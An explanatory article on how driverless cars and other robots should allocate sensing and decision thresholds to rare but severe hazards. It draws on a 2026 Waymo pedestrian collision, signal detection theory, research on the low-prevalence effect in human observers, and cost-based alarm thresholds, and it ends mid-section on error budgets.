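# How robots should allocate attention to rare but severe hazards

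## Why rare, severe hazards are hard to attend to

Robots that move among people, such as driverless cars, delivery robots and household robots, must divide limited sensing, computing power and time among everything around them. Nearly all of it is harmless, but very rarely something could kill or maim, and the robot has to respond in time. It also has to do its job. A car that brakes hard for every shadow that might be a hazard is of little use, and the car behind may run into it. Engineers, machine-learning researchers and psychologists who study human vigilance have each worked on parts of this problem. Most of the evidence comes from automated driving.

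### One scene, from sensor to brake

On the morning of January 23, 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She hurried across the street through the gap between that car and the large SUV in front. An empty driverless Waymo car coming the other way at 17 mph braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. This preliminary account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) by the NTSB, the US board that investigates transport accidents. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car's system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and braking cut its speed to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo estimates from its own model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

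Engineers usually describe the steps from such a first glimpse to braking as a chain. *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists four functions: sensing, perception, planning and control. Researchers commonly count prediction as a separate stage between perception and planning. In a car built this way, the cameras and other sensors return a few pixels or points at the edge of the SUV. Perception software groups them into an object, in this case a small pedestrian moving into the lane, and assigns it a category, a position and a speed. Prediction software then produces several paths the pedestrian might take over the next few seconds, with a probability for each. The planner compares the car's own possible paths against those and picks one, and the controller turns that path into brake pressure and steering angle.

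The system can lose track of the girl at any of these steps. Perception may merge her with the SUV, or prediction may overestimate the chance that she will stop at the edge of the lane. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) lists errors that accumulate from module to module and inconsistent objectives between modules among the design's weaknesses. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes more specifically that developers may tune perception to detection scores that have little to do with planning, and that prediction may yield futures the planner cannot use. A simple detection score, for instance, counts a missed pedestrian on the far pavement the same as one in front of the bumper.

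Delay also matters, because a car at 17 mph covers 7.6 metres a second and gets almost four metres closer during a half-second wait for a clearer picture.

An end-to-end system replaces most of this chain with one trained network that maps sensor readings to actions or a planned path. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes perception, prediction and planning in such a system as implicitly coupled within a single representation. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes images and text and outputs movements or a planned path. According to *BLUE* (2026), many driving models of this kind generate a description of the scene or a chain of reasoning before the control output. On the Santa Monica street, such a model might write that children are near stopped cars and then output a slower path.

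End-to-end training can favour whatever improves the final driving, including faint cues that no engineer thought to put on a list of object types, but it may leave no list of detected objects to check afterwards. Systems labelled "end-to-end" can also still have hand-overs between components. *MOJITO* (2026) observes that vision-language-action designs still tend to pass a compressed summary of the scene, one way, to a separate planner. If that summary omits the gap between two cars, the planner cannot recover it. Even if the model describes the children correctly in words, the design does not guarantee that the car will slow down.

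### Hazard, risk and relevance

For a robot, a hazard is a thing or situation that could lead to harm if the robot does not respond. The European Union's machinery regulation, which does not cover ordinary road vehicles, defines a hazard as "a potential source of injury or damage to health". The car industry's functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, has a narrower definition. As reproduced in the online glossary *ISO 26262 용어*, it requires the harm to come from malfunctioning behaviour of the vehicle's own equipment. This includes a brake failure but excludes a child running out in front of a car in perfect working order, even though she is the central case for allocating attention.

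Both texts treat risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, meaning the degree of injury or loss. Exposure is a separate quantity, easily confused with probability, which the consultancy Kugler Maag explains as how frequently an operational situation arises. A city car's exposure to rows of stopped vehicles is high because it passes them all day. The probability that a child runs out from any one row is tiny, but the severity is extreme if the car hits the child at speed. Rare severe hazards like this one occur in a tiny share of scenes but can cause death, serious injury or comparable loss.

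Salience is how strongly something draws attention. Relevance is how much an object should change the robot's plan, or, in experiments that add or remove the object and compare the results, how much it does change the plan. The two often differ. A flashing shop sign is salient but irrelevant, while a dark gap between two stopped cars outside a school is quite relevant but not very salient. The gap and the school were there before the girl became visible. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice opening its investigation, asks whether the car showed appropriate caution given the school, the drop-off hour and the young pedestrians nearby. Fast braking after she appeared does not show that the car had been cautious enough before then.

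"Attention" itself has three meanings in this field, and arguments go wrong when writers slide between them.

When people attend to some things, they process less of everything else that reaches their senses, so a driver can look straight at a cyclist and fail to notice them.

Most language and vision-language models use the transformer design, in which the network updates its representation of each image patch or piece of text by taking a weighted average over the others. The weights in this average are called attention weights. Researchers can plot them over an image, and some driving networks use such maps to highlight regions relevant to the car's behaviour. But a large weight on a patch containing a child shows only that information from that patch entered one averaging step, and later layers may discard it. To test whether the child affected the driving, researchers have to remove her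 from the scene and see whether the car's path changes.

The remaining meaning of "attention" is the engineering one, the allocation of a robot's sensors and computing time. This includes choosing where to point a camera, which part of an image to process at full resolution, whose future movements to predict in detail, and when to run a slower, more capable model. These resources are limited, so using them on one object leaves less for another before the next decision is due.

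### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory can be used to score any of these systems by whether a scene contains a hazard and whether the observer responds. Responding to a real hazard is a hit, and failing to respond to one is a miss. Responding to something that is not there, or that poses no real danger, is a false alarm. Not responding in a harmless scene is a correct rejection.

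These counts depend on two separate properties of the detector. Sensitivity is how well it can tell hazardous scenes from harmless ones, whatever its alarm threshold. (Doctors use the same word for the hit rate alone.) The alarm threshold, which psychologists call the criterion, is how much evidence the system needs before it reports a hazard or acts on one.

When hazards are rare, even an accurate detector's alarms can be mostly false. Suppose hazards occur in 1 of every 100,000 scenes, and a detector catches 99% of them but raises a false alarm in 0.1% of harmless scenes. Over 10 million scenes, it catches 99 of the 100 hazards and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. In general, if p is the share of scenes that are hazardous, h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is ph / (ph + (1 − p)f). When p is far smaller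 than f, false alarms far outnumber hits, even if h is 1.

Such an alarm is still useful, because a hazard is about 1,000 times more likely when it sounds: about 1 in 100, up from 1 in 100,000. A 1 in 100 chance of a child in the road surely justifies slowing down, but not an emergency stop every time. If each scene lasts ten seconds and this car stopped at every alarm, it would brake for nothing about once every three hours of driving and meet a real hazard about once every 280 hours.

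A robot can fail by missing a hazard or by overreacting to a harmless scene. Liu and Feng's *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024) gives the example of a jaywalker, where a small error in predicting the pedestrian's path can cause either failure. A missed alarm leads to overconfident driving and possibly a crash, while a false alarm leads to excessive caution. In the extreme case, the robot freezes, making no progress because no available action looks safe enough.

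Moving the threshold reduces one of these failures but increases the other. Suppose the illustrative detector gives every scene a score and sounds the alarm when the score exceeds the threshold, and that the scores of harmless and hazardous scenes each follow a bell curve of the same width. The hit and false-alarm rates above then imply that the centres of the two curves lie 5.4 standard deviations apart, and that distance is the detector's sensitivity. The table shows how the results over the same 10 million scenes change when an engineer moves the threshold, and how they change with a better detector whose curves lie 6.5 standard deviations apart.

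| Illustrative detector | Hazards missed, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 1 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Same detector, lower threshold | 0.1 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Same detector, higher threshold | 12 | 100 | 47% |
| More sensitive detector, threshold in between | 0.3 | 1,100 | 8% |

If the detector stays the same, moving the threshold to cut misses to a tenth multiplies false alarms by ten, and moving it to cut false alarms to a hundredth raises misses from 1 to 12. Only the more sensitive detector reduces both. Real scores seldom follow a bell curve so far out in the tails, so the exact figures are unreliable, but reducing one error with the same detector still increases the other. Where to set the threshold depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm, which has to be decided however good the detector is.

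### The curse of rarity

If both error rates improve only with better sensitivity, the natural response is to train a better detector. But rarity also makes training difficult, a problem Liu and Feng call the "curse of rarity". Safety-critical events are so uncommon, in a world that varies in so many ways, that most of the available data contain very little information about them. Liu and Feng prefer their term to the industry's usual "long tail", which they find vague, and they don't consider the shape of the probability distribution the essential point.

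Because scenes vary in so many ways, the shortage of examples is worse than a simple count suggests. A child may emerge from behind a van or a hedge, in rain or low sun, running or on a scooter. Ten such factors with five values each give nearly 10 million combinations, so even a large set of examples includes only a small fraction of them. Machine-learning researchers have methods for data with some categories much scarcer than others, but Liu and Feng put the limit of those methods at a ratio of about a thousand to one between common and rare categories. In safety-critical driving perception, the ratio often exceeds a million to one.

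Liu and Feng's mathematical argument concerns how a network learns. At each training step, the software takes a batch of examples, calculates how each one would change the network's parameters, and averages these changes to estimate the gradient, the direction of best improvement. Suppose the changes from ordinary scenes cancel out on average, so that only critical scenes contribute to the true gradient. In any actual batch, the ordinary changes won't cancel exactly, which adds noise to the estimate. Liu and Feng compare the usual average with one that sets the contribution of every ordinary scene to zero. Both are correct on average, but if changes from ordinary scenes are typically as large as those from critical ones, the variance of the usual estimate is at least 10^r times that of the other, where 10^−r is the share of scenes that are critical. For hazards in 1 of 100,000 scenes, r is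 5. Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples, the usual method would then need at least 100,000 times as many examples to reach the same precision.

Liu and Feng call this growth exponential, but it is so only because their measure of rarity, r, is a logarithm. Halving the probability of the critical event doubles the factor. Their assumptions are also strong, and they say they made them mainly to keep the theory clean. A car learns a great deal from ordinary scenes, such as how to stay in its lane, but very little about what to do when a collision is close. The theorem applies best to this second kind of learning.

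To address this by discarding the ordinary scenes, someone must first decide which scenes are critical. In a longer preprint of the same paper, Liu and Feng (2022) argue that collecting crashes may not be enough. The training data also need near misses, because the network has to learn from success as well as from failure. Even in a recording of a crash, much of the footage may be uneventful until somebody makes a dangerous move. Safer cars also get into fewer critical situations, so each improvement leaves fewer examples for the next.

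Rarity slows measurement as well as learning. Liu and Feng put the human benchmark at roughly one death per 100 million miles. If a fleet had exactly that rate, the chance of its driving N miles without a death would be about e^(−N/100,000,000), which falls to 5% when N reaches about 300 million. A company would therefore need about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence, from deaths alone, that its cars were no worse than human drivers. Any death would raise that requirement, and after each substantial software change it would be unclear how far the earlier miles still counted. Less severe crashes are more frequent, so they provide evidence sooner, but only indirect evidence about deaths.

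A robot may not need to meet a hazard many times before it can respond well, since people don't. Liu and Feng note that people typically learn to drive with less than a hundred hours of training. Few of them can have had a child run out in front of the car in that time, but they already know about children, schools and things that block the view. Liu and Feng see large language and vision-language models as a promising source of similar background knowledge for self-driving cars, but caution that such models sometimes hallucinate, confidently describing things that are not there.

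## How people detect rare dangers, and how they miss them

People need very little time to recognise danger on a road. *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) cites a test in which viewers needed on average 228 milliseconds of dashcam video to tell hazardous scenes from harmless ones with 80% accuracy. The hazards included animals, pedestrians and braking cars, on city streets and country roads. But half the clips in that kind of test contain a hazard, whereas almost none would on a real road. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Most of the early evidence for this effect came from still images, such as X-rays of luggage.

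### Rare hazards in a third of a second of video

Kosovicheva and colleagues tested whether the effect holds for road hazards by showing licensed drivers 333-millisecond clips and having them press one key for a hazard and another for none. Each hazardous clip ended just before the driver who filmed it visibly reacted, so participants could not use braking or swerving as a clue. After each answer, the screen showed whether it was correct. Hazards appeared in 220 of 440 clips in one session and in 20 of 500 in another session on a different day.

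The drivers missed 18.2% of the hazards when half the clips contained one, and 39.7% when only 4% did. False alarms fell from 8.6% of harmless clips to 1.4%. The drivers' sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell hazardous clips from harmless ones, did not change significantly, but their threshold for reporting a hazard rose when hazards were rare.

This change makes sense for someone trying to be right as often as possible. Over the 500 clips of the rare-hazard session, the participants' error rates work out to about 8 missed hazards and 7 false alarms. At the other session's error rates, they would have missed only about 4 hazards but raised about 41 false alarms. The higher threshold therefore more than doubled the misses but cut total mistakes from about 45 to 15. That is an improvement unless a miss is more than about eight times as bad as a false alarm, which it surely is when the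 hazard is a child in the road. The on-screen feedback, however, counted both kinds of mistake equally.

The researchers then varied the set-up, with new participants each time.

| Set-up | Hazards missed when rarer | Hazards missed when more common |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on every clip, 4% v 50% of clips hazardous | 39.7% | 18.2% |
| Same, with a chance to correct each answer | 34.1% | 18.0% |
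| Feedback only after a miss | 25.6% | 16.1% |
| No feedback on individual clips | 26.6% | 23.6% |
| Feedback on every clip, 1% v 10% hazardous | 56.9% | 36.6% |

Pressing the "no hazard" key out of habit explains little of the effect, since people who could correct their answers still missed a third of the rare hazards. Before the sessions with the rarest hazards, half the participants read a warning that people often overlook rare events, but they did not perform significantly better than the others.

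The groups were small, mostly 16 people, and at 1% prevalence each person saw only five hazards, so a single miss changed that person's score by 20 percentage points. Still, 54 of the 64 people who received feedback on every clip missed a larger share of hazards when hazards were rarer.

When hazards are rare, people can miss even the most dangerous ones more often. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, combined the same data with danger ratings of every clip from 48 other drivers. When people received feedback on every clip, they missed the most dangerous quarter of hazards at least twice as often at 4% prevalence as at 50%. The gap was 12 percentage points, compared with 32 for the least dangerous quarter, because people missed few of the most dangerous hazards to begin with. When participants could correct their answers,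 the gap for the most dangerous quarter fell to 6 points and was no longer significant under the researchers' strict test. Some of the worst misses may therefore have been accidental responses, but a driver who hits the wrong pedal may have no time to correct the mistake.

Song and Wolfe's analysis also found a small, statistically reliable effect without feedback, although the original comparison of miss rates had found none. So removing feedback shrank the effect but probably didn't eliminate it. Nobody can remove feedback from real driving, because drivers see for themselves whether they needed to brake.

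Watching a third of a second of video is very different from driving. Drivers can often watch a hazard develop and slow down early, and the prospect of a crash may make them more attentive. But even the 1% sessions contained about ten hazards an hour, far more than a driver would meet, and Song and Wolfe expect the effect to get worse as hazards become rarer. No experiment has measured the combined effect of these differences. The closest evidence comes from a simulator study that Kosovicheva and colleagues describe, in which drivers were slower to report motorcycles or buses when that type of vehicle was rare.

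### What feedback does to the threshold

The threshold shift also appears in searches for other kinds of target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched medical images, luggage scans or arrays of letters. Each compared a condition with targets in around half the trials to one with targets in far fewer, most often 2–5%. The average threshold shift was g = −1.80, measured in standard deviations, where a negative value means that people demanded more evidence when targets were rare. Psychologists usually call 0.8 large. The change in sensitivity, g = 0.13, was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices.

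Feedback after every trial made the shift larger by nearly one standard deviation, probably because when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that nothing was there, so observers learn to expect nothing on the next trial. Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that drivers learn to expect no hazard in the same way, whenever they brake and then see that they did not need to.

The pooled figure of 1.80 may be too high. Shifts were larger in small studies than in big ones, as would happen if researchers had left small studies with disappointing results unpublished. Caruso and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to real differences between experiments, but they cannot rule out publication bias from their data. They also lacked usable figures for more than half of the roughly 140 effects that met their criteria. Still, only a great many contrary results would bring the average to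 zero.

In some tasks, rarity has the opposite effect. When people sort coloured patches into blue and purple without feedback, and blue patches become rare, they start calling ambiguous patches blue. Song and Wolfe looked for this effect in the dashcam data and did not find it, perhaps because road scenes vary much more than coloured patches.

### Long watches

People also get worse at watching as time passes, even if events stay equally frequent. Norman Mackworth demonstrated this in his classic clock test, published in 1948, in which observers watched a ticking clock hand for an occasional double step. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* (Chan and Chan, 2022) reviews research that found this vigilance decline can begin within 10 minutes in simple monitoring tasks. More varied or engaging tasks can slow it.

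Fatigue and boredom might also seem to explain the low-prevalence effect, since a session with few targets is duller. Chan and Chan tested this with continuously changing displays, which are closer to lifeguarding than to checking bags one at a time. In their first experiment, people watched 35 slowly changing coloured discs for 15 minutes and pressed a key whenever one turned green. They were more likely to miss a green disc, and slower to respond, when 10 appeared in the session than when 60 did.

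In a second experiment, participants watched for two kinds of target at once, a green bar and a vertical bar, with one kind six times as common as the other. General alertness should affect both kinds equally, but people still missed more of whichever was rarer. Adding frequent, unimportant targets to keep an observer busy therefore doesn't stop them from missing rare ones. In another experiment, Chan and Chan measured alertness separately by asking people to detect flashes, and found no difference in alertness between sessions with frequent targets and sessions with rare ones.

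A person who supervises a self-driving car faces both problems. The supervisor has to watch for long periods, and the better the car drives, the less often the supervisor has to act. Song and Wolfe similarly suggest that the hazards left on safer roads may be easier to miss because they are rarer.

### What helps people find rare targets

Most of the obvious remedies for the low-prevalence effect fail. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that left the effect in place, including making people wait before answering, filming them, showing them half the display at a time, and using an eye tracker to point out areas they had not yet looked at. Having two people search each display helped in one experiment but not in another.

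The effect did disappear when experimenters asked people which item looked most like the target, instead of whether a target was present. People then often picked out the rare target. But with this question, people choose an item in every display, including the harmless ones. Other researchers therefore added a second step, in which people decided whether the chosen item was a target. The effect returned at that step, so people could evidently rank a rare target first and still not report it.

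Bursts of frequent targets work better. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people searched long runs of images with rare targets and no feedback, interrupted by a short run with frequent targets and feedback on each answer. They lowered their threshold for reporting a target during the burst and kept it lower afterwards. Other experimenters got a similar effect by falsely telling people that some of their correct "nothing there" answers had been misses.

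Rewarding people more for finding rare targets helps a little. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) had people look for three objects, the most common of which made up 70% of the targets and the rarest 10%. In one experiment, the rarest object earned seven points and the most common one point, so frequency times reward was the same for both. People were still slower to find the rarest object and missed it more often, which suggests that they gave frequency more weight than reward. The gap was smaller than in a separate experiment where every object earned two points, but this comparison was exploratory, and the evidence is clearer for speed than for misses. Some earlier experiments with only one kind of target had fully restored detection by deducting more points for a miss than for a false alarm.

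Becker and colleagues mixed single "probe" trials with a known target into the ordinary trials instead of grouping them in a burst. Airport security software similarly projects images of guns and bombs into X-rays of real luggage, mainly to train screeners and check their performance. In the laboratory, people looked for a letter T among similar shapes, and 10% of ordinary trials contained a target. Adding 50 probes to 250 ordinary trials improved detection in the ordinary trials about as much as a single burst of 50 trials did.

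The probes mostly helped people find targets that resembled them. In a second experiment, people searched for either a T or an O. When every probe contained a T, they found more of the Ts in ordinary trials but no more of the Os, and the reverse was true when every probe contained an O. People got slightly better at finding a target that appeared in only a fifth of the probes. This is a serious limitation for real searches in which dangers look different from one another. Probes containing guns and knives might help people find other weapons if they think of all weapons as one category, but these experiments did not test that.

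### Looking and deciding

A person can miss a visible target by never looking at it, or by looking at it and failing to recognise it. To find out which error the probes reduced, Becker and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 people searching for a T or an O, with one letter in 80% of the probes and the other in 20%. With probes, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. The share of targets that people never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, while the share they looked at but failed to recognise did not change significantly. Early in each search, people looked more often at shapes resembling the more common probe letter, but they did not inspect more items before giving up. These results suggest that the probes changed where people looked, known as the guidance of search, but not the evidence they needed to identify a target.

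Caruso and colleagues, by contrast, attribute the low-prevalence effect to the threshold. Both conclusions could be right, because a remedy can offset a problem without acting on its cause, as glasses do. The two groups also measured different things. In the pooled experiments, researchers estimated threshold and sensitivity from people's answers about whole displays, and someone who never looks at the target gives the same "nothing there" answer as someone who looks and isn't convinced. False alarms help separate a cautious observer from an insensitive one, but people in the probe experiments raised so few that the researchers couldn't calculate either threshold or sensitivity.

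An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024), makes it harder to treat the threshold as a single setting. In it, people watched letters drift across a screen for 24 minutes. Rarity increased misses as much as it does in still displays, even though the task had no separate searches to give up too early, which is how psychologists had explained many such misses. Becker and colleagues propose that rarity raises the threshold for inspecting an item at all. They cite eye-tracking of still displays in which people had never looked at about three quarters of the rare targets they missed.

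So a shift in "the threshold" may reflect a reluctance both to look for hazards and to report them. The mix probably depends on the task. The dashcam clips ended almost before viewers could move their eyes, so incomplete search can explain few of those misses. It could explain many more when a driver watches a crowded street for several seconds.

### Threats that grab attention

Some psychologists hold that evolution has given people a faster route to detecting certain dangers, especially snakes. Many experiments appear to support this, but they seldom tested rare threats. *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* (Zsido, Hout and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier studies that mostly showed people four to nine neatly arranged pictures and included a threat in half or all of the trials. In the paper's first experiment, 115 people searched 32 scattered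 objects for either a snake or a rabbit, which appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. People missed both animals more often when they were rare, and the increase was about the same for each. They also took longer to find snakes than rabbits. Across this and a second experiment, with 224 participants in all, people were slower and less accurate with threatening targets. However, the participants knew what they were looking for, so the result is weak evidence about whether an unexpected snake would interrupt someone doing something else.

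Other findings on threat are just as fragile. *Does Threat Have an Advantage After All?* (Zsido, Csatho and colleagues, 2019) had already suggested that flaws in the usual search task might explain conflicting results. *Spider vs. guns* found that attention favoured pictures of spiders but not of guns, although participants rated the guns as unpleasant. Christine and Ranald Hansen reported in 1988 that an angry face stands out in a crowd of happy ones, but Purcell, Stewart and Skov showed in 1996 that dark blotches in the doctored photographs had caused the effect. Experiments with better pictures have since produced mixed results.

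The evidence that threats draw attention is stronger for looming objects, which expand in view as if approaching. Franconeri and Simons found in 2003 that they draw attention even when people have no reason to look for them. But Skarratt, Cole and Gellatly later found that receding objects draw attention too, so movement in depth may matter more than threat.

Even a reliable reflex of this kind would protect people from few rare hazards. It can start only when the danger is visible, and it responds mainly to a narrow set of shapes and movements, none of which are present in a gap between parked cars. People may also look at a hazard without judging it dangerous enough to act on, as the dashcam experiments showed for hazards that other drivers had rated as extreme.

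### Teaching new drivers where to look

Researchers who study drivers distinguish overt hazards, which are in plain view as they develop, from covert ones, which stay hidden until late. In *Analysis of hazard perception characteristics based on driving behavior*, drivers collided in 18.1% of covert-hazard cases and 1.9% of overt ones. *Effects of hazard types on drivers’ risk rating and hazard response* used a video test and found that how quickly drivers responded to overt hazards was mainly associated with their driving experience, not with how risky they rated the hazards.

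Hazard-anticipation training is meant to give new drivers some of that experience quickly. In the American programme RAPT (Risk Awareness and Perception Training), learners study pictures of road scenes, such as a truck stopped beside a crosswalk, and mark the places where someone could be hidden. They then get an explanation of what they missed and try again. In simulators and on real roads, trained drivers look towards such places more often than untrained drivers do. They learn to check spots that look empty but could hide a hazard, which greater sensitivity to visible threats would not teach them.

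Improving where drivers look does not necessarily reduce crashes. In a trial published in 2016, Thomas and colleagues tested RAPT for NHTSA with more than 5,000 newly licensed Californians aged 16 to 18. Training had no significant effect on crashes overall in the following year. Trained young men had nearly a quarter fewer crashes than untrained young men, but young women showed no significant change. Because the benefit appeared in only one sex and there was no overall effect, another trial is needed to confirm it.

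Epstein and colleagues got a clearer result from a different kind of training. In a trial published in 2022, they randomly assigned 152 teenagers with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder either to a course that trained them not to look away from the road for long or to a control course. Cameras in the teenagers' cars recorded what happened each time the car moved abruptly. Over the next year, 3.4% of these events were collisions or near-collisions in the trained group, against 5.6% in the control group. This result supports training drivers to keep their eyes on the road, but the trial didn't test whether they knew where on the road to look.

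### What carries over to machines

A trained network also learns base rates. Suppose a network learns to give accurate probabilities from data in which half the scenes are hazardous, and it gives an ambiguous scene a 50% chance of being hazardous. If only 4% of the scenes in its training data had been hazardous, but the data had otherwise looked the same, it would give that scene a 4% chance. Software that reports a hazard only above 50% would then ignore the scene, much as the participants in the dashcam experiments did. An engineer can lower the software's threshold to 4% by changing one number, though this causes more false alarms, whereas warning people about their bias did not measurably change their threshold.

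Those participants kept their sensitivity when hazards became rare. A network trained on few hazards may never develop that sensitivity, and adjusting its threshold will not fix the problem.

The eye-tracking results matter for any robot that examines only part of its view closely. If an early stage selects image regions by how often they have mattered before, it may skip an unusual one, and lowering the final alarm threshold won't help because later stages never examine that region. Engineers can look for this fault as Becker and colleagues did, by counting hazards the system never selected separately from those it selected but failed to recognise. The probe trials also suggest that teams adding synthetic hazards to training data should check whether the network improves on hazards unlike the added ones. People mostly did not improve on such hazards, but networks learn differently, so each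 network needs its own test.

Unless its designers let its parameters change during operation, a network has no direct counterpart to vigilance decline. Given the same input, it should produce the same output in the tenth hour as in the first minute, and a run of false alarms does not make it less likely to raise another. But people often label the footage used to train such networks, and they have to search hours of harmless video for rare hazards. They can pause and replay a clip, which the dashcam participants could not, but a company would still benefit from mixing known hazards into their work and counting how many they find.

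## Specifying how often a robot may miss and how often it may overreact

An engineer can move a robot's alarm threshold by changing one number, but needs a reason to choose a particular value. Decision theory provides one based on only three quantities: the probability of a hazard, the loss from a false alarm, and the harm that a response would avert.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose a car's software gives a scene a probability p of containing a hazard, and the car can either slow down or carry on. If there is no hazard, slowing down has a cost C, made up of a few seconds' delay, some discomfort and a small chance that the car behind runs into it. If there is a hazard, slowing down averts harm worth B, after allowing for the cost of slowing down. The average gain is pB and the average loss is (1 − p)C, so slowing down is worthwhile when

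pB > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p / (1 − p) > C / B.

The left side of the second inequality is the odds of a hazard. The car should therefore act when these odds exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm that acting prevents. If a needless slowdown does 1 unit of harm and slowing down for a real hazard prevents 10,000 units, the car should slow down whenever the odds are higher than 1 to 10,000.

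B can be much smaller than the harm the hazard might do. If the car is already too close for braking to help, B is near zero no matter how severe the crash would be.

Detectors supply evidence, so it helps to rewrite the rule in terms of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation would be if a hazard were present than if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the observation are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. If π is the prior probability of a hazard, the car should act when

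likelihood ratio > (C / B) × (1 − π) / π.

If missing a child is 10,000 times as bad as slowing needlessly, and the prior probability of a child is 1 in 100,000, the right side is about 10. A flicker of movement under a parked van would then be enough to justify slowing if it were ten times as common with a child behind the van as without one. The chance of a child would still be only about 1 in 10,000, so about 9,999 of every 10,000 such slowdowns would be needless.

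The threshold for the detector's evidence also depends on the place. Outside a school at drop-off time, the prior probability of the hazard might be 1 in 10,000, and the car should slow down without further evidence. On a fenced motorway, the prior might be 1 in 10 million, and the evidence would have to favour the hazard by a factor of 1,000 before the car should slow down. A single fixed threshold will therefore be wrong in most places.

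The same formula explains much of what drivers did in the dashcam experiments. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, a fall in prevalence from 50% to 4% should raise the required likelihood ratio from 1 to 24. On a real road, a miss can be thousands of times worse than a false alarm, which lowers the required ratio again.

The rule works only if the probabilities are roughly right. If a robot's network estimates the probability of a hazard as 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 1,000, the robot will ignore scenes it should act on. Engineers seldom have enough examples of hazards to check probabilities that small. Errors in the costs also matter proportionally. For example, doubling C doubles the evidence required.

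### The smoke detector principle

In *The smoke detector principle* (2018), Randolph Nesse, a founder of evolutionary medicine, used the same argument to explain why the body so often overreacts. He treats coughing, vomiting and panic as defences that do little harm compared with the catastrophe they sometimes prevent. An animal that hears a noise should flee when the probability of a lion exceeds the harm from fleeing divided by the harm from staying when a lion is there. If fleeing burns 100 calories and an attack does harm equivalent to burning 10,000, the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%.

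Nesse's version uses a probability where the rule above uses odds, because the animal bears the loss from fleeing whether or not there is a lion. Subtracting that loss from the harm averted makes the two rules identical. Nesse concludes that 99% of responses will be false alarms, but this is true only of noises right at the threshold. Louder noises more often come from lions, so the share of false alarms among all responses would be lower.

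The lion example assumes that fleeing gives complete protection, but braking often doesn't. It also treats each alarm separately. That works when alarms don't affect each other, however many there are, because if one response is worth making, so are a thousand identical ones. The rule needs correcting when earlier alarms make the next response more harmful or less effective. For example, a car that brakes ten times along one street may collect a queue of impatient drivers, some of whom will overtake where it is unsafe.

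People also stop trusting alarms that are usually wrong, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Smoke detectors give people some reason for this distrust. *Identifying Characteristic Fire Properties with Stationary and Non-Stationary Fire Alarm Systems* reports that automatic systems accounted for 42.7% of Poland's false fire alarms in 2021 but only 1.3% of its real ones. These shares don't show how often an alarm is right, because that also depends on the total numbers of real and false alarms, but they suggest that most people who report a real fire noticed it themselves.

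Laboratory studies of trust often use alarms that are right far more often than a rare-hazard alarm can be. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, half the products that participants inspected were faulty, and even the worse of two alarm systems was right 70% of the time when it signalled a fault. In the earlier base-rate example, only about 1% of alarms were real. Such an alarm may be good enough to make a car ease off the accelerator automatically, but a human supervisor would soon learn to ignore it. Designers therefore need a higher threshold for alerting a person than for a mild automatic response.

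### From one decision to an hour of driving

An error rate has practical meaning only when its unit is specified, such as per decision or per scene. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so if 0.1% of them are false alarms, it raises 36 false alarms an hour. If the 0.1% instead applies to separate ten-second scenes, as in the base-rate example, the car raises about one every three hours. To limit needless hard stops to one per 1,000 hours, the car could raise at most one false alarm in 36 million decisions.

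Engineers can reduce false alarms by waiting for several frames to agree, but errors in successive frames are not independent. Whatever fooled the detector, such as a reflection that looks like a pedestrian, is usually still there a tenth of a second later. If the errors were independent, a car that braked only after three alarms in a row would brake needlessly about once every 28,000 hours. If one in a hundred of those 36 hourly alarms came from something that lasted all three frames, the car would brake needlessly about once every three hours.

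Misses cluster in the same way. If a detector missed a visible child in 10% of frames, and each miss were independent, it would miss the child in ten successive frames only once in 10 billion times. But if the child's coat matches the hedge, the detector may fail in all ten frames for the same reason.

Pooling evidence over time still helps. When observations are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so four frames that each favour a hazard by a ratio of 2 give a combined ratio of 16, enough to pass the threshold of 10 in the earlier example. If the frames are nearly identical, the true combined ratio stays close to 2, and software that multiplies anyway will overestimate the evidence for a hazard. A second type of sensor, or a view from a metre further along, adds more evidence than another nearly identical frame. Waiting also carries a risk, because a car at 50 km/h travels 5.6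 metres in 0.4 seconds.

### Dividing a budget of errors

A developer that uses rates per hour can work backwards from the harm it will accept. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), under which EU countries approve fully automated vehicles, suggests an indicative target of 10^−7 deaths per hour of operation. That is one death in 10 million hours or, at an average of 30 mph, one in 300 million miles, which is a third of the human rate that Liu and Feng use.

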